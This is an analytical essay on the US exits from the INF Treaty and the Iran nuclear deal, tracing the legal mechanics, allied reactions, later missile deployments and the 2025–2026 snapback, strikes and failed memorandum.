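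Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the delay further in November 2018. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a ship- or air-launched missile from land if the launcher was fixed and built only for testing. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Each test looked legal on its own, but the treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before its fuel ran out, not by how far it flew in a given test. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a prohibited range.

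The United States never published the test data, but it said it had given Russia the test coordinates, the mobile launcher's designation and the names of the companies that made the missile. Until Washington named the missile in late 2017, Russia denied that it existed. Russia then said that the 9M729 was an upgraded short-range missile and that its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometers. In January 2019 the Russian military invited foreign officers and reporters to a display. PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* (2019), a briefing from a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that the visitors saw a launcher, a canister and drawings, but no missile.

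Outsiders could not check the missile's range themselves, but the American case was much stronger than Russia's. Administrations of both parties found that Russia had violated the treaty. NATO governments, which had received intelligence briefings, at first called a violation only "the most plausible assessment," but in December 2018 they stated it as their own conclusion.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with the target missiles used in American missile defense tests, with armed drones, which Russia considered a kind of cruise missile, and with the Mk-41 launchers at the missile defense sites in Romania and Poland. The third complaint had the most substance, because on American warships the Mk-41 fires Tomahawk cruise missiles with ranges that the treaty prohibited on land. The State Department replied that the land version lacked the software and fire-control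 equipment to launch them. The Congressional Research Service judged that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned system, because nobody had fired a ground-launched cruise missile from one. But it also noted that the treaty did not require the two versions to look different, so Russia had to rely largely on American assurances.

### From an airport tarmac to the exit

Trump announced the decision on October 20, 2018, in reply to a reporter at an airport in Nevada. He said the United States would not let Russia "go out and do weapons, and we're not allowed to" (Trump 2018, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*). He said he would be happy if Russia, China and others all agreed not to build such missiles, but that otherwise the United States would develop its own.

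European governments had not expected the US decision to withdraw, and several objected. The European Union urged Washington to consider the effect on its allies' security, and Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, warned of "many negative consequences." *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reported similar criticism from Japan, even though Japan lies within range of China's missiles and stood to gain from American missiles to counter them.

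Their objections changed little except the timetable. The White House later said that Trump gave Russia a final 60 days to comply after consulting the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and other allies. On December 4 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach. He said the United States would suspend its obligations unless Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance," and promised that it would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime.

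The two governments met in Geneva on January 15, 2019. Russia reportedly offered to exhibit the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly a prohibited distance. In return, it wanted the Americans to show that their launchers in Romania could not fire offensive missiles. The Americans refused, saying an inspection could not establish the missile's range. They would accept only the destruction of every 9M729 and its launcher. This demand had little chance, because Russia would have had to admit the violation and scrap a weapon it had already deployed. The American objection to the inspection was technically sound, but Washington also passed up a chance to answer Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania.

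On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. Talks in Beijing and Geneva produced no agreement, and the treaty ended on August 2.

### Suspension and withdrawal on the same day

*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes two legal steps the State Department took at once. The department suspended American obligations immediately, citing Russia's material breach and customary international law, which on this point matches Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV of the treaty, a supreme-interests clause nearly identical to the one Bush had used. This time the department specified the "extraordinary events", naming Russia's continued noncompliance and the missile responsible.

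If the United States had only given notice of withdrawal, it would have remained bound until August by a ban it believed Russia was ignoring. If it had only suspended its obligations, the treaty would have stayed in force, and the United States would have had to resume those obligations if Russia complied.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the INF Treaty as Soviet successors, so lawyers could dispute whether it fell under the rule for two-party treaties in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or the stricter rule for treaties with more parties. The administration avoided that dispute by withdrawing under Article XV of the INF Treaty.

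Suspending the treaty allowed the United States to flight-test and produce banned missiles from February 2, six months before the exit. Research was already legal, and the Pentagon had begun studying a new land-based missile in December 2017. During the suspension, the United States could still have canceled the withdrawal, as Trump had offered, if Russia had destroyed its banned missiles by August. The 60-day ultimatum was shorter than the period the Vienna Convention usually allows for objections, but the United States had been raising the violation with Moscow for more than five years.

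Congress resisted this withdrawal less than it had resisted others. In a defense law passed in 2018, before Trump's announcement, it stated its view that Russia was in material breach and that the United States was "legally entitled to suspend" the treaty. It made no comparable statement about withdrawing. Democrats later introduced bills to withhold money for the new missiles until an ally agreed to host them, but these bills would not have restricted the withdrawal itself.

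### How much the change of government mattered

Obama negotiated with Russia over its violation of the treaty, though Trump said in Nevada that he did not know why Obama "didn't negotiate or pull out." Obama wrote to Putin about the violation in 2014, and in November 2016 his administration called the first meeting of the Special Verification Commission in sixteen years. It stayed in the treaty because it thought the treaty still served American and allied security and hoped that exposing the violation would restrain Russia. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that Russia had not deployed the missile, since deploying it would confirm to the world that it was cheating.

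Russia deployed the missile a year later. Trump therefore inherited a worse situation than Obama had faced for most of his time in office, which is the best argument that the exit was more than a new president discarding an old agreement. The White House counted more than 30 meetings with Russia over nearly six years, and Russia had not even admitted the violation. If the United States had stayed, it would have accepted a ban that only it obeyed, and other governments might have concluded that violating arms control agreements carried no penalty.

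The Trump administration at first decided to stay in the treaty. After a review that took most of 2017, it announced that it would press Russia through diplomacy, sanctions on the companies involved and research on an American missile, all of which the treaty allowed. A senior State Department official called the treaty a "pillar of international security and stability." Defense Secretary James Mattis had told the Senate that Russia's violation would not give it a significant military advantage.

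The main change between that decision and October 2018 was that John Bolton, a longtime critic of the treaty, had become national security adviser. Diplomats said he persuaded Trump to leave despite opposition from the State and Defense Departments, according to Nukewatch's *US to Begin INF Treaty Pullout Next Month After Russia Missile Talks*. Three days after the announcement, Bolton called the treaty "outmoded" in Moscow and compared leaving it to Bush's exit from the ABM Treaty.

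Calling the treaty "outmoded" was largely a reference to China, which had never been a party. The White House noted that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the prohibited ranges. Even perfect Russian compliance would not have limited those missiles. The day after the United States withdrew, the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, said he favored putting American missiles in Asia "sooner rather than later."

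Pentagon officials disagreed about whether this was militarily necessary. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty* pointed out that General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, had said American ships and aircraft could already hit the relevant targets in China. There was also no realistic prospect of China joining the treaty, because it would have had to destroy 95 percent of its ballistic missiles, as the Arms Control Association estimated in *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*.

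Critics also argued that leaving did nothing about the 9M729 missile and let Russia blame Washington for the treaty's end. They were right that it freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked, but the treaty was already a weak constraint, since Russia had shown no sign of giving them up while it was in force.

Russia's breach would have put any president under pressure to respond, but a different one might have chosen countermeasures within the treaty, as Obama did and as Trump did for almost two years. Bolton and concern about China strongly influenced the timing and the decision to leave the treaty rather than only suspend it. Joe Biden's administration later planned missile deployments that the treaty would have banned, so leaving did not remain the preference of one party.

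### NATO's support and European unease

The ultimatum's 60-day deadline helped the administration win over its allies. On December 4, 2018, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding of a material breach, though they did not comment on the ultimatum. By the day of the exit, the allies fully supported the withdrawal and assigned Russia "sole responsibility" for the treaty's end.

At a security conference in Munich in February 2019, Merkel called the treaty's collapse "really bad news" but "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. She said the United States and Russia had canceled a treaty designed for Europe, "and we are left sitting there."

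European governments were also reluctant to host new missiles. NATO said it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, but it did not rule out conventional ones. Poland usually wanted more American forces, but its foreign minister said the country was "definitely even against" having such missiles on its soil, though it would work out a joint response with its allies.

### Russia's moratorium

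Putin suspended Russia's participation on the same day that the United States suspended its own, and he confirmed the suspension by decree in March. He ordered work on a land-based version of the Kalibr naval cruise missile and on a new hypersonic missile. The Kalibr order was odd, because American intelligence reportedly believed that the 9M729 was already a land-based Kalibr.

He also pledged that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region of the world until American ones appeared there, and he invited NATO to promise the same. NATO refused because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. By early 2019, US agencies counted four battalions with just under 100 missiles. Russia maintained that the 9M729's range was too short to have been banned, so it could keep them all without breaking its own pledge. The United States had no comparable missile to refrain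 from deploying.

Russia also never published the moratorium's exact terms or allowed anyone to verify it, and it apparently did not cover production or testing, according to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium*. In October 2020, Putin improved the offer by suggesting that NATO inspect the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, on the Baltic, to confirm that no 9M729s were there, in return for Russian inspections of the sites in Romania and Poland. The Americans had turned down a similar exchange in Geneva.

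The United States and Russia came closest to replacing the treaty in the winter of 2021–22. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) recounts that Russia proposed a mutual ban on placing intermediate-range missiles within range of the other's territory, and that the Biden administration agreed to discuss limits and transparency measures. Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

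On August 4, 2025, Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that the conditions for its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles "have ceased to exist" (The Moscow Times, *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments*, 2025). It blamed American deployments. The US Army had indeed sent its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks from land, to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025.

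But the moratorium applied region by region, and those deployments were in Asia and the Pacific. In Europe, the US Navy had taken a related container launcher to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in 2023, and the United States had announced a deployment to Germany that had not yet happened. Russia was preparing to put a new missile, the Oreshnik, in Belarus. Three days before the ministry's statement, Putin had said the Oreshnik was in serial production. Meduza considered the missile the most likely reason for ending the moratorium, and the sequence of events supports that.

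### New missiles on both sides

Russia first fired the Oreshnik in November 2024, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) says the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometers. The end of the INF Treaty made it easier to deploy such a missile openly, but Russia had started on the technology long before. The US government traces the Oreshnik to the RS-26, a missile Russia tested between 2011 and 2013. One of those tests covered about 5,800 kilometers, just far enough for Russia to classify the RS-26 as an intercontinental missile outside the treaty. In the next two tests, the missile flew only about 2,050 kilometers. American senators had worried about this loophole when they debated the treaty in 1988.

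Lewis and colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield near Krichev, in eastern Belarus, as the Oreshnik's likely base. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Russian brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). Belarus's foreign minister, in an interview, called the deployment a "forced measure" in response to militarization in the European Union (Миронов, 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*). Russia may also have added a fifth battalion of 9M729s.

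The exit had a more direct effect on American weapons, since the treaty would have banned the Army's Typhon launcher if armed with Tomahawks. The launcher is a variant of the Mk-41. That makes it easier to understand why Russia suspected that the launchers in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawks, though it does not prove that they could. Engineers had designed the Army's Precision Strike Missile to fly no farther than 499 kilometers, just under the treaty's 500-kilometer limit, but the Army tested it beyond that distance in October 2021. The Army first sent its new hypersonic missile system abroad in July 2025, to Australia, and took Typhon to Japan that September.

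American plans have gone less smoothly in Europe. In July 2024 Biden and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, agreed to station an American unit with Typhon launchers in Germany until Europeans had built their own long-range missiles. Trump's second administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026 (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). The German defense minister, Boris Pistorius, described the plan as an agreement between two leaders who had since left office. Pentagon officials reportedly worried that the missiles would provoke Russia (ntv, *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?*, 2026).

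Germany then decided to buy the weapons itself. Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in July 2026 that the United States had agreed to sell Germany Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). The first missile may not arrive until 2031, two years later than planned, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

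## The Iran nuclear deal, 2018, and its consequences to 2026

Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, five months before he announced that he would leave the INF Treaty. Barack Obama's administration had concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015 with Iran, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the European Union. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when Trump left. The deal was only a political commitment, so he could leave at once.

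### What each side gave up

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either purpose. The early stages take the most effort, so enriching to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

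In 2015 Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges installed. The Obama administration estimated that it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Under the deal, Iran put about two thirds of the machines into storage, shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. By the administration's estimate, it would then have needed about a year. The limits expired at different times:

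| Commitment | Expiry |
| --- | --- |
| Enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type | January 2026 |
| Enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms | January 2031 |
| Enrich no uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | January 2031 |
| Let inspectors monitor centrifuge production | January 2036 |
| Let inspectors monitor uranium mines and mills | January 2041 |

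The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked compliance. Iran also provisionally applied an Additional Protocol, which gave the agency wider access to nuclear-related sites. *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (Tabaar, 2025) cites the arms control scholar Steven Miller, who found that no country had ever voluntarily accepted so many constraints or so much transparency.

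In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions on January 16, 2016. The most valuable concession for Iran was the lifting of American secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran by cutting them off from American banks and customers. The United States kept most of its ban on American companies trading with Iran. Iran's gains therefore depended on European and Asian companies, which would invest only if they believed the United States would not punish them later.

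### An unsigned deal

Nobody signed the deal, which describes its steps as "voluntary measures." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal*, the Obama and Trump administrations both treated it as nonbinding, though some lawyers disagreed.

Obama had little hope of getting a treaty, which needed 67 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 54 seats, and nearly all of them opposed the negotiations. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in July 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." A nonbinding deal also let a president restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, had a similar reason to favor a nonbinding deal, because a vote in the Iranian parliament could have turned voluntary steps into legal duties.

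During the negotiations, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter on March 9, 2015, that the next president could "revoke such an executive agreement with the stroke of a pen" and that future Congresses could change its terms. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter propaganda and replied that international obligations survive a change of government. That is true of binding agreements, but the Obama administration was not negotiating one. The senators had the legal category slightly wrong, since the deal was weaker than an executive agreement, but the next president did withdraw from it in 2018, as they had warned could happen.

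Congress also claimed a role. In May 2015 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which barred the president from waiving sanctions laws while Congress reviewed a deal. Congress could block sanctions relief by passing a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto the resolution. He needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, rather than the 67 needed to approve a treaty. That September, 42 Democratic and independent senators blocked a final vote on the resolution. Congress had reviewed the deal without approving it, and Obama's successor inherited a commitment that lacked majority support in Congress.

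The UN Security Council strengthened the deal by unanimously adopting Resolution 2231 on July 20, 2015, before Congress had finished its review. The resolution ended the earlier UN sanctions once Iran had carried out its first steps. It also endorsed the deal and urged governments to implement it, but the Council uses stronger verbs to impose a duty. China later accused the United States of violating the resolution by leaving the deal, and Washington denied any obligation to stay.

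Resolution 2231 contained the snapback, the procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the sanctions would return. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes, as they could when the Council voted on new sanctions. Iran had nothing comparable to use against the United States. If the United States violated the deal, Iran could take the dispute to a joint commission and then stop meeting its own commitments.

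### The case against the deal, and the inspectors' findings

Trump campaigned against the deal but stayed in it for his first fifteen months. The review law required him to report to Congress every 90 days on whether Iran was complying, and he twice certified that it was. On October 13, 2017, he refused to certify again, relying mainly on another part of the law, which required him to judge whether the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions by a fast-track procedure, but Congress did not do so.

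In January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers for what he said was the last time, and gave the Europeans until May to agree on fixes for the deal's flaws. By May, Pompeo and Bolton, who both wanted to leave the deal, had replaced two advisers who favored staying in it.

The Trump administration's best argument was that the deal's limits would expire. Even if Iran complied perfectly, it would be free to build an industrial-scale enrichment program after January 2031. Obama had acknowledged in a 2015 interview that in years 13 to 15 of the deal, the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. By then Iran would have had a decade and a half of trade and oil income, and European companies invested there would have resisted new sanctions. On this view, it was better to use American economic pressure in 2018 than to wait.

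The deal also barely covered Iran's missiles. Resolution 2231 only called on Iran not to develop missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and that request was to lapse in 2023. The deal did not restrain Iran's support for armed groups in Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Yemen either. Israel and several Arab governments complained that sanctions relief helped pay for them. On April 30, 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse. The files documented Iran's work on a nuclear weapon before 2003, which Iran had always denied.

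Trump brought these complaints together on May 8, when he said the United States could not prevent an Iranian bomb "under the decaying, rotten structure of the current agreement." The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Quarterly Updates for (16 Feb 2018 — 15 May 2018)* quotes him alongside the IAEA's frequent assurances that Iran was complying. Iran had slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected this both times. The Israeli files proved that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work, but they did not show that it was enriching more uranium than the deal allowed.

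Trump's complaints were compatible with the inspectors' findings, since he mostly objected to what the deal left out or allowed to expire. This exit therefore differed from the US exit from the INF Treaty, where the other side had broken the central ban. His objections also make a weaker case for leaving when he did, because the enrichment limits had almost thirteen years left. Trump gave them up in the hope that Iran would accept permanent ones. Two weeks later, Pompeo published twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment, and Iran accepted none of them.

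### Leaving without notice

The deal had no withdrawal clause and no notice period. Congress had written the main sanctions into law and let the president suspend them for a few months at a time, so Obama's promise of sanctions relief required repeatedly renewing the waivers. Trump could break that promise by not renewing them. The Congressional Research Service concluded that he probably needed no one's consent to leave the deal, and that Congress had delegated to the president the power to reimpose the sanctions.

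The Trump administration could have left in a more orderly way through the deal's dispute procedure, which allowed a participant to bring a complaint and, if it stayed unresolved, to stop carrying out its commitments. The administration "opted not to do so," according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement*. Using the procedure would have required the United States to show that Iran had breached the deal, and it had little evidence of a breach. The Treasury gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business in Iran, depending on the industry. All the sanctions were back by November 5, 2018.

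The withdrawal also led the United States to end a second agreement, which, unlike the nuclear deal, was legally binding. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. In October 2018 the court ordered Washington to allow exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran while it considered the case. Pompeo announced the same day that the United States would end the treaty.

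### Europe tries to keep its side

Britain, France, Germany and the European Union expressed "regret" at the US withdrawal and promised to keep the deal going, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018). Iranian President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would stay in the deal as long as it received the economic benefits. Governments could keep their own sanctions lifted, but the benefits came from companies, which had to choose between doing business with Iran and with the United States.

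The European Union tried to change that choice by law. In August 2018 it extended its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation written to counter American sanctions on Cuba, to cover the restored sanctions on Iran. The statute forbade European companies to obey those sanctions without permission and let them sue for losses. It also required European courts to disregard American judgments enforcing the sanctions. But a company could avoid the ban fairly easily by saying it had left Iran for commercial reasons.

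The French oil company Total had the clearest reasons to leave Iran. It held a majority share in a gas project there worth about $5 billion. But American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, American investors owned more than 30 percent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. Losing access to American banks, investors and assets would have hurt Total more than any European fine. It gave up the project in August 2018.

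Britain, France and Germany next tried to avoid the American financial system. In January 2019 they created INSTEX, a company in Paris meant to settle trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. A European importer who owed money to an Iranian seller would pay a European exporter whose goods had gone to Iran, and a matching body in Tehran would do the same on the Iranian side. This could work only if Europe bought roughly as much from Iran as it sold. Europe had mainly bought oil, which the three governments left out for fear of American penalties. They limited INSTEX to goods such as food and medicine, which the American sanctions already exempted.

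INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Trade between the European Union and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Although the European governments wanted to honor the deal, the American exit took away most of its value to Iran.

### Iran's breaches

For a year after the US withdrew, Iran kept to the deal's limits while its oil exports collapsed. In early May 2019 the Trump administration ended the last sanctions exemptions for countries that bought Iranian oil. On May 8, the anniversary of the withdrawal, Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing some of the limits in stages, and gave the other participants 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking.

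Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit at the start of July 2019 and the 3.67 percent limit a week later. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In January 2020, two days after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, it said it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges, but the inspectors remained. Iran argued that the deal permitted these steps because it allowed a participant to reduce its commitments when others did not keep theirs, and it said it would reverse them if the sanctions ended. Those early breaches were easy to undo and look designed for bargaining.

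Iran's later breaches were far more serious. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's former weapons program, in an attack widely attributed to Israel. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent, which began in January 2021. In February Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring under the deal. After sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant in April, it began enriching to 60 percent, a level no power reactor needs. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. If enriched further, this would be enough for roughly ten bombs.

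### The failed snapback of 2020

In 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the deal it had left. Resolution 2231 was due to end the UN's embargo on conventional arms sales to Iran that October, and the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and the other eleven members abstained. On August 20 Pompeo notified the Council that the United States was starting the snapback, which would have restored the embargo and all the other earlier UN sanctions.

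Only a "JCPOA participant" could start the snapback of UN sanctions. The Trump administration argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and had no provision for removing a country from the list, so US rights under the resolution did not depend on whether the US still carried out the deal. This argument was reasonable based on the text alone.

*What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, a memorandum by the former American ambassadors Pickering and Luers, answered that a state cannot give up the duties of participation and keep the privileges. They cited the White House's announcement that it was "ending United States participation" and Bolton's reply, when a reporter asked him in May 2018 about using the resolution, that "we're out of the deal." They also noted that Washington had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had stopped meeting its own commitments before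 Iran did.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, opposed the American attempt. The United States declared the sanctions restored on September 19, but Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act because it was uncertain whether they had been, and other governments continued to treat them as lifted. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. By leaving the deal, the United States had given up its strongest means of punishing Iran for breaking it, which the resolution's drafters had designed largely to meet American concerns.

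### The guarantee Biden could not give

Biden had promised to return to the deal if Iran did the same, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. The Americans never refused to meet the Iranians directly, but Iran insisted on working through European go-betweens. Iran wanted sanctions relief first and a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal.

Biden could not guarantee Iran that later presidents would stay in the deal, because a political commitment would not bind his successor and a treaty faced the same obstacle in the Senate as in 2015. In February 2022, 33 Republican senators wrote to him that the next president would probably tear up any deal the Senate had not approved. Even a treaty would not have met Iran's demand in full, since Bush had left the ABM Treaty and Trump the INF Treaty without asking the Senate. American officials offered only an assurance that Biden himself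 intended to stay in the deal as long as Iran complied.

The negotiators looked for other ways to slow or deter another US exit. They discussed letting foreign companies finish their contracts if the United States left again. Iran also wanted to store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart them quickly. Stored centrifuges would have protected Iran better than a written promise, but they would also have shortened the time it needed to make a bomb, which the United States was trying to lengthen.

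Other disputes contributed to the talks' failure. Iran wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of terrorist organizations, and wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia held up a nearly finished text by demanding protection for its trade with Iran. Tabaar reports that Rouhani's allies accuse Iranian hardliners of obstructing the talks at an estimated cost of $1 trillion. By the autumn of 2022, Iran was violently suppressing mass protests and supplying drones to Russia, and the Biden administration had stopped pursuing a deal.

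### Strikes in 2025 and the European snapback

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within weeks ordered a new campaign of economic pressure. This time he told his UN ambassador to work with allies on the snapback, which the Europeans could still start. American and Iranian envoys began talks in April. Washington demanded that Iran permanently dismantle its enrichment program, a much stricter condition than the 3.67 percent cap of 2015.

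On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its basic inspection obligations under the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which apply with or without the deal. Israel attacked the next day, two days before another round of talks was due. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan on June 22. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which lost track of the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

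Britain, France and Germany started the snapback on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the option was due to expire. They had offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The Security Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief on September 19, and a week later it rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to delay the snapback. The UN sanctions returned on September 27, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts.

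China, Russia and Iran do not accept the result. They argue that the Europeans had also stopped keeping their commitments and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. This argument resembles the one that almost the whole Council made against the United States in 2020. The Europeans had a better answer to it than the United States, because they had never declared that they had left the deal. The dispute was still going on in the Council in September 2026.

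### The war and the memorandum of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. A ceasefire followed in April. On June 17 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, which opened 60 days of negotiations on a final settlement.

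Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) prints the agreement's 14 points as American officials dictated them to reporters. The United States promised to end its naval blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and release frozen funds. It also promised to end all sanctions on a schedule to be agreed, and to help develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Iran repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be settled. The memorandum left the future of enrichment to the final deal.

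Under the 2015 deal, Iran dismantled equipment before it received sanctions relief. The memorandum reversed that order. Negotiations on the nuclear program could start only once the United States had begun lifting the blockade, waiving oil sanctions and releasing money. A "binding" Security Council resolution was to back the final deal, whereas Resolution 2231 had mostly urged action rather than required it. The US withdrawal in 2018 probably explains both terms, though the closure of the strait also gave Iran more bargaining power than it had in 2015.

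The memorandum had the same weakness at home as Obama's deal. Senators of both parties demanded a vote under the 2015 review law, and Trump sent them the text, according to *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (Roll Call, 2026). Luke Schumacher argued in *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) that a deal without Senate approval would last no longer than Obama's. He added that the Iranians also had to wonder whether the deal would survive Trump's term, given how often Trump had changed his mind about his own agreements.

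The agreement lasted about three weeks. It required Iran only to use its "best efforts" to let ships through the strait safely, and the two sides soon disagreed about what that meant. The United States struck Iran on June 26 after an alleged Iranian drone attack on a commercial ship. More attacks on shipping and heavier American strikes followed, and on July 8 Trump declared the ceasefire "over," according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). Iran announced on July 18 that it would no longer carry out its obligations. The 60-day period ended on August 17, and the United States imposed new sanctions a week later, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

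Each government blames the other. Trump says Iran attacked ships it had promised to let pass. *Islamabad MoU*, published that August by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, called the American signature "hollow from the start." The collapse did not follow a change of government, so it cannot be explained by a new president rejecting a predecessor's work.

By late autumn Trump no longer wanted a replacement deal. On November 12 he wrote that the United States did not need one because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" He also moved Vice President JD Vance to domestic work, soon after Vance had proposed direct talks in a letter to Tehran (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). On November 28 he told American troops that Iran was getting "every chance to make a deal" (IANS, *Trump says US no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). But three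 days later he ruled one out "in any way, shape, or form," adding that Iran had not "lived up to what they were supposed to be doing" (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). He said he wanted a long-term end to the war (Reuters, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026).

The nuclear question remains unresolved after the bombing. In a report of November 13, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium, and asked for access to verify how much is there.

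### How much did the exit cause?

Those who blame the US exit can point out that Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for more than three years, including a full year after Trump left the deal, and began to exceed them only when the promised trade had disappeared. If both sides had kept the deal, Iran would still be limited to 3.67 percent enrichment and a stockpile of 300 kilograms, and inspectors would still have daily access. Without the uranium now in the Isfahan tunnels, Israel and the United States would have had a much weaker reason to attack in 2025, and the Europeans would have had no grounds for the snapback.

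Defenders of the exit answer that Iran made its own choices. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, while Biden's envoys were in Vienna offering to restore the deal, and kept adding to its stockpile for four years. They also argue that the deal had only postponed a crisis, which Trump brought forward. The snapback was due to expire in October 2025 and the main centrifuge limits in January 2026, so by their account any president in office today would have faced an Iran with a growing program and fewer restraints.

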